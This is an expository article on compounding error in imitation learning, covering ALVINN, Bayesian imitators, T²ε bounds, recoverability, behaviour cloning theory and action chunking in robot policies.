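# Compounding errors in imitation learning, and Bayesian imitators that ask for help

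## Imitation as prediction, and what changes when predictions become actions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the imitator, learns to act by copying a person or program that already acts well, called the demonstrator. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to write down as rules, as with driving a car or gripping a wet cup. In the simplest version, the imitator studies a recording of what the demonstrator did in each situation, learns to predict those choices, and then does what it predicts the demonstrator would do.

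In the theory of pure prediction, a learner's total error over an unlimited future stays below a fixed and fairly small number. That theory stops applying once the predictions become actions, because a wrong action changes what the imitator encounters next and can lead it into situations it has learned nothing about. Researchers call the resulting growth of mistakes compounding error.

### A car that learns from a driver

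ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. A neural network is a program with many numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs match the desired ones. Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the vehicle to the road's centre. It did not yet learn from a human driver. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

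For the next version, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had the network learn while a person drove the van. The network received the camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and training adjusted it to reproduce the person's steering direction at that moment. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had never encountered.

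The driver and the trained network each follow a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action given the situation or the whole history so far. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so driving half a mile at 20 miles per hour is a 90-second task with 2,250 steering decisions.

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to recorded demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, with no further contact with the demonstrator. It remains a standard way to train robots. For policies that output probabilities, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe training as minimising the average of −ln π(a | h), where a is the action the demonstrator took, h is the history before it, and π(a | h) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The penalty is about 0.1 if the policy gave the demonstrated action a probability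 of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses d_π for the distribution of states that a policy π visits, where a state is the situation at one step. We could estimate d_π by running the policy for T steps many times and counting how often each state turns up. Behaviour cloning makes the average error small over the demonstrator's distribution of states, but once the imitator acts, the states it meets come from the imitator's own distribution. Most statistical learning theory assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution. Ross and colleagues point out that imitation breaks this assumption because each prediction affects the inputs that follow.

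Pomerleau met this problem when training a network to drive. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so a recording of competent driving has no examples of getting back from the edge. Pomerleau had warned in 1989 that the network would need to see recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving. In the version that learned from a person, software created the missing examples. It shifted every camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction to match, so that one frame became fifteen training examples.

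That works for a van on an empty road, where the likely error is a sideways drift and geometry gives the right correction. It is much harder to say what the shifted image would be for a sales representative who emails clients, an example from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). A relationship with a client also can't be restarted. Cohen and colleagues contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. The first agent acts in separate episodes, so the damage from an error ends with the episode. Only the full history of what has happened so far completely describes the second agent's state.

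### Predicting with many demonstrator models

Behaviour cloning ordinarily produces one policy, whereas a Bayesian imitator keeps a collection of demonstrator models, each a full hypothesis about the demonstrator's policy. Each model starts with a prior weight, the probability given to it before any data. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model had given to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights. The imitator predicts the next action using the Bayesian mixture, which is the average of the models' predictions weighted by their posterior weights.

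Suppose a road has a row of puddles, and the driver can pass each one on the left or on the right. Model A has the driver go left with probability 0.9, model B with probability 0.3. The prior weights are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the mixture's first prediction for "left" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The driver goes left. The weights become 0.18 and 0.24, and division by their sum turns them into 0.43 and 0.57. Two more passes on the left continue the process:

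| Passes on the left so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's probability of "left" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

If A is the true model, the mixture's prediction approaches 0.9. In general, how fast a mixture's prediction approaches the true model's depends on how we measure the gap between them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

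KL divergence is asymmetric, which matters a good deal for imitation. If a demonstrator never swerves into the oncoming lane, and an imitator does so with probability 0.01 but otherwise matches the demonstrator, then KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. KL(imitator‖demonstrator) is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) stress in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a Bayesian imitator can be relied on to keep only the first of these divergences small.

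The guarantee for passive prediction needs one substantial assumption, realizability, which means that the true demonstrator policy is among the models considered. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter regards this as no serious constraint if the collection of models is large enough. In principle, the collection can include every policy that a computer program could compute, with smaller prior weights for longer programs. Cohen and colleagues are less comfortable with the assumption, and concede in their 2022 paper that a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator.

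Under this assumption, Hutter derives the bound in a few steps. Let π_d be the true policy, ξ the mixture, and w the true model's prior weight.

1. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence of actions is a weighted sum over all the models, and one term of that sum is w times the true probability. The other terms cannot be negative. So ξ(sequence) ≥ w × π_d(sequence).
2. The ratio π_d(sequence)/ξ(sequence) is therefore at most 1/w, and its logarithm at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence.
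3. A sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is the expected KL divergence from the true prediction to the mixture's at that step. All these divergences together come to at most ln(1/w).
4. The squared error at a step, meaning the squared differences between true and predicted probabilities added up over the actions, never exceeds the KL divergence at that step. The summed expected squared error is therefore at most ln(1/w) as well.

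Hutter proves this for any sequence of symbols. The result also applies to a driver's actions because all the demonstrator models share the same road, so the road's contribution to the probabilities cancels in the ratio.

With w = 1/1,000,000, the bound is 13.8 over the whole future. Each step at which the mixture's probability for some action is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average there can be at most 1,380 such steps. At ALVINN's 25 images a second, that is at most 55 seconds' worth of poor predictions, however long the driving lasts. With a much worse prior, where w is one in a trillion, the bound only doubles.

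The argument doesn't require the driver to be simple, consistent or deterministic. Ray Solomonoff first showed that a mixture converges quickly in expectation, as *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) notes. Unlucky runs can still have much larger errors than expected, but *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reports that these are rare. If we measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, the chance that the total error exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is below one per cent for c = 10.

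### When the prediction chooses the action

When he turns from predictions to decisions, Hutter also assumes "that the action itself does not influence the environment." This holds for a weather forecaster, because forecasting rain does not make it rain. It fails when ALVINN drives, because its steering affects which camera images it receives next.

The expected values in the bound are averages over histories that the demonstrator generates. This is the right average for an imitator that sits in the passenger seat and predicts what the driver will do. When the imitator drives, it generates the history itself and may reach states that the demonstrator never reaches, such as the verge of the road. Errors in those states add nothing to the sum, so a total of 13.8 places no limit on how the imitator behaves there.

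Very small errors in familiar situations are enough to lead the imitator into unfamiliar ones. Suppose that at each step the choice is between staying on the road and swerving towards the verge, that the driver never swerves, and that the mixture gives the swerve a probability of 0.001. Over the 2,250 steps of the half-mile drive, the summed squared error is 0.0045 and the summed KL divergence is 2.25, both well inside the bound. The imitator predicts the driver's actions very well. But if it drives by sampling its own actions from the same probabilities, it has an 89 per cent chance of swerving at least once in that half mile.

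Once the van is on the verge, past data may be no help. Suppose two models, C and D, agree perfectly in the middle of the road, but on the verge C steers back and D carries straight on. Every frame from the middle of the road multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays where the prior put it, however long the demonstration lasts. If they are the only two models and started with equal weight, the mixture steers back with probability one half. Cohen and colleagues make the general point in the 2024 paper that in a novel setting a Bayesian imitator must give real credence to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. One half correctly expresses the imitator's uncertainty, but using it as a steering policy puts the van in the ditch half the time. The demonstrations don't cover the ditch either, so mistakes can continue there,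 which is how the total error can grow with the square of the horizon.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* gives a version of the bound that quantifies the loss of protection. Given a history x that has already occurred, the expected KL divergence from then on is at most ln(1/w) + ln(ξ(x)/π_d(x)). If the mixture would produce x once in a thousand runs and the demonstrator once in a billion, the second term adds about 13.8. If the demonstrator would never produce x, the bound is infinite. Even this version assumes that the demonstrator chooses the actions from x onwards.

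It also treats the actions within x as evidence about the demonstrator, which they are not if the imitator chose them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this mistake with a small example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from many such demonstrations. When the model only predicts, it correctly gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has chosen, predicts the prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, updates on that choice as though the expert had made it, and again predicts the prize with certainty, even though the true probability is one half.

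Suppose the imitator in the puddle example acts alone from the start, with weights of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. It samples each action from the mixture and updates its weights as if the driver had taken that action. Over time the weights will still converge, and the imitator will become almost certain of A or of B. It will settle on A in 20 per cent of runs and on B in 80 per cent, whichever of them describes the driver, because its only information about the driver is the prior.

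Ortega and colleagues fix this fault by treating the imitator's own actions as interventions, the term in causality theory for variables set from outside. The imitator's choice then does not change the weights, and only what follows from the choice counts as evidence. For example, the imitator learns where the prize is when it opens a box and finds a frog. If the imitator can already see everything the expert knew, treating its actions as interventions gives the same result as treating them as evidence.

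When the van is on the verge, the repair removes false evidence but doesn't add any true evidence, because neither what the van does there nor what happens to it carries information about what the driver would have done. Only an action by the driver in that position could make the weights of C and D diverge. Cohen and colleagues base their 2022 imitator on this principle. It updates its weights only at steps where the demonstrator chose the action, and it tends to let the demonstrator choose when its plausible models disagree.

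## Why small errors can grow with the square of the task length

Pomerleau's shifted images reduced compounding error in one van. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how bad the problem can get. If an imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator meets, then over a task of T steps it can do worse than the demonstrator by as much as T²ε. A student who gets each question wrong with probability ε on an exam of T questions expects only Tε wrong answers, because a wrong answer doesn't make the next question harder. An imitator's mistake can lead to more mistakes on all the remaining steps, which adds the second factor of T.

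### From an error rate to a total cost

Suppose that each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, so the total over T steps lies between 0 and T. For a van, the cost could be 1 for each step off the road and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. The error rate ε is the probability, averaged over the T steps, that the imitator would choose a different action from the demonstrator in a state drawn from the demonstrator's distribution. We can estimate ε by having the imitator predict the demonstrator's actions while the demonstrator drives.

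The bound follows in four steps.

1. Imagine two identical vans on identical roads, with the same gusts of wind and the same traffic. The demonstrator drives one and the imitator the other. Until the imitator makes a mistake, both vans are in the same state and have the same cost.
2. Let ε_t be the imitator's error probability in the states where the demonstrator is at step t. The imitator's first mistake can fall at step t only if the demonstrator's van is then in a state where the imitator would err. So the probability of a first mistake at step t is at most ε_t.
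3. After that mistake the vans part, and ε carries no information about what the imitator does next. In the worst case it pays 1 at step t and at every later step, while the demonstrator pays nothing. The extra cost is then T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
4. Adding up over all the times at which the first mistake could fall gives an expected extra cost of at most T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T). The ε_t average ε, so they sum to Tε, and the extra cost is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

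The extra cost also can't exceed T, so the full bound is the smaller of T and T²ε. Once ε reaches 1/T, the bound no longer rules anything out. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the quadratic bound still holds for a demonstrator that acts partly at random if ε is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities.

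The bound is proportional to the maximum cost per step, so if a crash could have a cost of 1,000 in a single step, the bound would be 1,000 times larger. The argument also requires ε to be the true error rate on the demonstrator's states, which may be higher than the rate on the training recordings. It allows for the worst case, in which the imitator never recovers from a mistake, because ε does not rule this out. In many real tasks, the imitator can recover, and the total cost grows more slowly.

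### A worked example

An imitator on a 100-step task might err with probability 0.0001 at each step. If it repairs every mistake at the next step, each mistake causes one bad step, and the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

Now suppose the first mistake is never repaired. It falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over t, as Rajaraman and colleagues do, gives an expected 0.50 ruined steps for these numbers. The chance of any mistake is still only about one per cent, but a mistake now ruins about 50 steps on average.

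| Steps in the task | Expected bad steps, each mistake repaired at once | Expected bad steps, first mistake never repaired | Smaller of T and T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3,679 | 10,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps doubles the damage with repair and quadruples it without repair. The growth slows in the last row because the imitator is already more likely than not to make a mistake somewhere in 10,000 steps, and it can't be lost for longer than the task lasts.

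The half-mile drive in ALVINN's van had 2,250 steps, and the imitator swerved with probability 0.001 at each step. If it never got back on the road after its first swerve, it would spend about 1,356 steps, or 60 per cent of the drive, off the road on average.

### A small environment that reaches the bound

In the table, the damage without repair is at most about half the bound, because the mistakes are spread evenly over the task and late ones affect only the few steps that remain. The full T²ε requires all the error to fall on the first step. Ross and Bagnell built an environment where this happens, and Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) describe it in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*. The environment has three states, s0, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2.

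- Every episode starts in s0. Action a1 leads to s1, and action a2 leads to s2.
- Whoever enters s1 or s2 stays there until the episode ends.
- The demonstrator takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1. In s2, which it never visits, it would take a1.
- A step costs 0 if the action is the one the demonstrator would take in that state, and 1 otherwise.

One example is an imitator that takes the wrong action in s0 with probability εT, always acts correctly in s1 and always acts wrongly in s2. The demonstrator spends only one of its T steps in s0, so the imitator's average error on the demonstrator's states is εT/T = ε. When the imitator acts, it enters s2 with probability εT and then incurs a cost of 1 at all T steps, including the first. Its expected cost is εT × T = T²ε, which equals the bound. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, it enters s2 in one episode in a hundred on average, and the cost of that episode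 is 100.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that one recording shows a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, so behaviour cloning that copies it never enters s2. The example therefore shows that an error rate of ε can't by itself guarantee anything better than T²ε, but not that behaviour cloning must do this badly with a given amount of data. They construct harder environments to prove that. Brantley and colleagues did get failures in the three-state environment, in simulations of up to 500 steps, by drawing the cloned policy at random from policies that were still plausible given the recordings. Behaviour cloning did well on average over 500 trials but very badly in some, especially with few recordings.

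Quadratic growth also occurs without states that trap the imitator. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. The formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a sequence of zeros and ones in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error makes them right again. For T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 0.50 mistakes, and for very long sequences about half of all outputs are wrong.

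Errors can also grow quadratically in tasks with no fixed end. If each step counts for γ times as much as the step before, with γ just below 1, then 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that the worst-case growth is quadratic in 1/(1 − γ), using another environment with one starting state and two that the agent can never leave.

### Recoverability

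How long a mistake matters depends partly on the task. A driver can easily correct a van that has drifted 20 centimetres but cannot drive one out of a ravine. Ross and colleagues measure this difference, called recoverability, with a number u. Suppose the imitator takes one wrong action and the demonstrator immediately takes over. Then u is the most this action can add to the total cost from that point on, in any state the imitator can reach. If the demonstrator needs three costly steps to get back to normal, u is about 3. If it can never get back, u can be as large as T.

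Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the *imitator* visits. The proof compares a series of drives. In the first, the demonstrator drives all the way. In each later drive, the imitator takes one more step at the start before the demonstrator takes over, until in the last the imitator drives alone. Consecutive drives therefore differ only in who decides at one step. At that step, the two choose differently with probability ε on average, and a different choice adds at most u to the cost because the demonstrator drives from there on. There are T such changes, so together they add at most uTε. When u is a small constant, this total grows with T instead of T².

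Recoverability is not enough if we know the error rate only on the demonstrator's states. In the three-state environment, u is 1 because a demonstrator in s2 knows what to do and incurs no further cost. The imitator doesn't know what to do there, so its error rate on its own states is εT. In the example, that is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 on the recordings. The formula then gives 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, the same cost as before.

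*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) connects the two error rates through C, the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the imitator visits a state and how often the demonstrator does. The imitator's error rate on its own states is at most Cε, and the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of uTCε and T²ε. If a driver is near the verge in one frame per thousand, the imitator is there in five per thousand, and no other state has a larger ratio, C is 5. In the three-state environment C is infinite, because the demonstrator never visits s2. Pomerleau's shifted images helped by lowering the corresponding ratio between how often the imitator visits a state and how often that state appears in the training data.

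Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use two small environments in *Of Moments and Matching* to separate mistakes that a demonstrator could repair from those it could not. In LOOP, the imitator can stray into a state that no recording covers and keep making mistakes there, although the demonstrator would leave it in one step. In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the imitator into a costly state with no exit, so knowing what the demonstrator would do there doesn't help. They prove that in tasks like CLIFF, the extra cost can grow with the square of the task length T even if the imitator's error rate is constant on the states it visits itself. To keep the extra cost proportional to T, the error rate must shrink in proportion to 1/T, so a task ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate.

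In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) therefore advises reading one factor of T as an effective horizon, meaning how long a single mistake can keep causing trouble. If a driver can return ALVINN's van to the middle of the road within two seconds, a mistake affects at most 50 of the 2,250 steering decisions in the half-mile drive. With u = 50 and an error rate of 0.0001 on the states the imitator itself reaches, uTε is about 11 bad steps, whereas T²ε is 506. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with only one car, for which the effective horizon of a wreck is all the time the agent has left.

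### Telling compounding error apart from other failures

A cloned policy can drive off the road for several reasons. Bagnell describes a car in a video game, steered by a linear formula fitted to a person's driving, that left the track three or four times a lap. He attributes this to compounding error after ruling out other causes. Overfitting, where a policy learns accidents of its training recordings, would have made its errors much larger on recordings kept out of training, but the two error rates were close. Adding a very large amount of data didn't help either. Nor was a linear formula too simple, since the same kind of formula almost never left the track after training with DAgger, a method that collects the person's corrections while the learner steers.

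A change in the world between training and use can look like compounding error. If the demonstrations are recorded in summer and the imitator drives in snow, it also meets states it hasn't learned about. In that case, testing the imitator's predictions on a new recording of the demonstrator in snow would show a high error rate before the imitator had driven at all. If compounding is the only problem, the error rate on a new recording is low, and the errors appear only when the imitator drives. The derivation of T²ε assumes that the two vans drive on the same roads, so it doesn't cover a change such as snow.

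Some cases are harder to classify. Spencer and colleagues discuss a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who is braking nearly always keeps braking the next moment, so repeating the last action predicts the driver's behavior very well, even on recordings kept out of training. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another, and the car keeps braking. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that such policies misidentify the causes of the demonstrator's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree with that diagnosis for the experiments they examined, because the learner could observe all the relevant variables, and unlimited data covering every situation would have taught it the right rule. They blame limited data or too restricted a class of policies, and say the imitator's own actions then turn a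 small error into a lasting one.

If the model class is wrong, no policy the imitator can represent matches the demonstrator. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separate this source of error from too few demonstrations, which more data can address, and from a poor search among the available policies, which better optimisation can address. Neither remedy helps if a car's sensors can't make out a hand signal that the human driver obeyed. All three sources contribute to ε, and compounding determines how much total cost a given ε produces. A wrong model class is especially troublesome in long tasks because it sets a minimum ε, while the accuracy needed to rule out quadratic damage keeps rising with T. Since such an imitator must make some mistakes, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it has to act in the environment to find out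 which ones are costly.

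## When errors compound and when they do not

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations an imitator needs to reach a given ε, or whether a better method could avoid the second factor of T. Theorists have since found tasks where the extra cost must grow with T², and others where it grows linearly, grows exponentially, or doesn't grow at all. The growth rate depends mainly on whether one rule covers every step of the task, how much an episode can cost in total, and whether actions come from a short list or a continuous range.

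### A quadratic limit for every method

Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that no learning method can avoid quadratic growth in the number of steps without further assumptions. Suppose a task has |S| possible states and T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the imitator has N demonstrations. For every method there is a task in which the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at least the order of |S|T²/N. Behaviour cloning of a deterministic demonstrator never does worse than this order, so in the worst case other methods can improve on it only by a constant factor.

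*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea behind the proof. At each step, the imitator has a chance of about |S|/N of making a mistake because it is in a state where no recording shows what the demonstrator does at that step. It can't recover from a mistake, and every step from then on costs 1. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is about |S|t/N. With |S| = 10 states and N = 10,000 demonstrations, the expected extra cost is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200.

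The limit holds even if the imitator can query the demonstrator during N training episodes. A query reveals the demonstrator's action only in a state the imitator has reached, and the damage comes from states it never reached in those episodes. However, the theorem doesn't cover an imitator that can still query after training when it meets an unfamiliar state, like the one Cohen and colleagues designed.

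Knowing how actions change the state does help. A driver who knows how steering moves the van can work out how to get back to the road without having watched anyone do it. With this knowledge, the extra loss can grow as slowly as T^(3/2) instead of T^2, which for 100 steps means 1,000 instead of 10,000. The 2021 paper proves that this rate is the best possible when there are at least three states.

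### When behaviour cloning escapes the limit

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the number of demonstrations an imitator needs does not depend on T. Their imitator chooses from a list of candidate policies by minimising the −ln π(a | h) penalty, known as the logarithmic loss. The demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is on the list. Let |Π| be the number of candidates and R the largest possible total cost of an episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is then at most

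8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N.

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this is 1.5 per cent of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps.

1. Minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable. Standard statistical theory then keeps the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole episodes below 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/N. Each recording counts as one example, however long it is.
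2. Let p be the probability that the imitator and the demonstrator choose differently at least once in an episode. When the demonstrator is deterministic, p is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.
3. This probability is the same whichever of them drives. As in the T²ε argument, the two vans stay together until the first disagreement, so a passenger in either would witness one equally often. The proof can therefore switch from the demonstrator's states to the imitator's without any loss.
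4. If the two never disagree, their episodes cost the same. If they do disagree, the costs differ by at most R, so the expected extra cost is at most Rp.

Foster and colleagues bound the chance of making any mistake directly from the data, instead of adding up T error rates. This removes one factor of T from the T²ε bound. The other factor of T, which represents the damage a mistake can do, is replaced by R. R equals T if every step can incur a penalty of 1, but equals 1 if the only penalty is for failing to arrive.

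This doesn't contradict the quadratic limit, because that limit allows the demonstrator to follow a different rule at every step. What it does in some state at step 3 is then no guide to what it does in the same state at step 4. With 10 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ policies that use one rule throughout, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies with a separate rule for each of 100 steps. The logarithm of |Π| is 6.9 in one case and 693 in the other. Separate rules thus make the logarithm T times as large, and if R is also T, the formula of Foster and colleagues grows with T² as well:

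| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of an episode limited to a constant | No growth with T | Growth with T |
| Each step can cost up to 1 | Growth with T | Growth with T² |

Most practical imitators belong in the left-hand column. A neural network such as ALVINN's uses the same learned parameters at every step, which Foster and colleagues call parameter sharing.

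They also prove that the linear growth in that column can't be improved in general, even when the imitator can query, mistakes are easy to repair, and there are only two candidate policies. Queries do help in some kinds of task, such as those with separate rules and easy recovery, or those where the first decision is very hard to copy but its consequences are easy to repair. In the second kind, the imitator can learn the repair in a few episodes and give up on copying the first decision.

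This result depends on the demonstrator being deterministic and matching one of the candidates. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and each step can incur a loss of 1, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², even with a single shared rule. If no candidate matches the demonstrator, a factor of T also returns, because behaviour cloning that minimises wrong actions can have an extra loss of order RTε, where ε is the error rate of the best candidate. People rarely satisfy either condition, which is the result's practical weakness.

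In 2024, Foster and colleagues varied the task length T for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling the rewards to keep R the same. The imitators did not do noticeably worse on longer tasks. Each imitator used the same network design as its demonstrator, so a policy matching the demonstrator's was available to it.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These proofs treat every action as either right or wrong, but a steering angle is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which an imitator learns every action to within about 1/n from n recordings, yet has zero probability of matching the demonstrator exactly. The error rate ε is then 1 and the T²ε bound is useless, so a useful theory has to measure how large the errors are and whether they grow.

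Engineers call a system exponentially stable if the effect of any small disturbance fades at a steady percentage rate. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can compound even when a learner copies a smooth, deterministic demonstrator in such a system. They construct a family of stable tasks in which the learner's error can be made small on the demonstrator's states, but its error when acting on its own is larger by a factor of at least the order of 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth policy based on the current state, provided that any randomness in the policy is the same in all states.

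The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings, because the demonstrator never strays sideways in the relevant part of the task. Let a be the strength of the imitator's response to a sideways deviation. For one choice of the constants, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + a in one system and by −0.95 + a in the other. Deviations shrink in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works for both. The best compromise, −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5 per cent a step in either system, or about 37-fold in 50 steps. The first small deviation comes from another part of the task, where the demonstrator's action is hard to learn precisely.

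Both systems would be stable if the imitator did nothing. But it has to copy the demonstrator's responses in the direction that the recordings do cover, and this cancels an interaction that keeps the first system stable. The recordings fit two possibilities that require different corrections, as they did with models C and D on the verge of the road.

If the system may amplify disturbances, the worst-case factor is on the order of 2^T, and no method that learns from ordinary recordings alone can avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this worst case. For example, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the recorded states are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's path.

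*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics also avoid exponential growth in error. In action chunking, the imitator predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out without observing again. If the system is stable by itself, a deviation fades during a long enough chunk before the imitator can respond to it wrongly. If the system is unstable by itself but the demonstrator can stabilise it, engineers can add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording. The recordings then include corrections, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did, but here the demonstrator makes them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, the imitator can avoid exponential growth without repeatedly querying the demonstrator.

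### Why action chunking helps robots

Nearly all recent large robot policies use action chunking, which means they choose several actions at a time. Two studies from August 2026 tested a common explanation for this practice and found it at best incomplete. The explanation is that an imitator that decides once every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound.

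In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy therefore makes as many decisions as an ordinary one. They also tested a policy that picks its delay at random at each step. The table gives percentage success rates on simulated tasks from the Libero and Robomimic collections, with the best chunk length or delay for each.

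| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay helps about as much as chunking or more, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason for the improvement there. Lazzati and colleagues still think that chunking reduces compounding, because an older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less and so looks more like the recordings. In their worst-case analysis, the error of an ordinary policy can grow as 2^T, whereas chunks and delays of k steps both reduce this to (k + 1)^(T/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, the bound falls from 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, though both numbers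 are far too large to predict a real robot's error.

On Robomimic, a fixed delay did worse than chunking, and a random delay closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an effect like averaging several models, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages. Random delays also matched chunking on a real robot arm in three tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 trials per policy. These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking.

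Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the demonstrator instead, comparing humans with programs whose actions depended only on what the policy could also observe. Human demonstrators pause, remember what they have tried and follow plans that the camera can't record, so a policy that receives only the latest two images can't reliably reproduce this behaviour. Every policy predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many it carried out before taking a new observation.

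Policies trained on human demonstrations did best in all four simulated tasks when they carried out an intermediate number of actions in a row. When the programs gave the demonstrations, one action at a time was best. In a task where the robot screws a leg into a table, adding hidden pauses and repeated movements to the program made longer runs of actions useful again.

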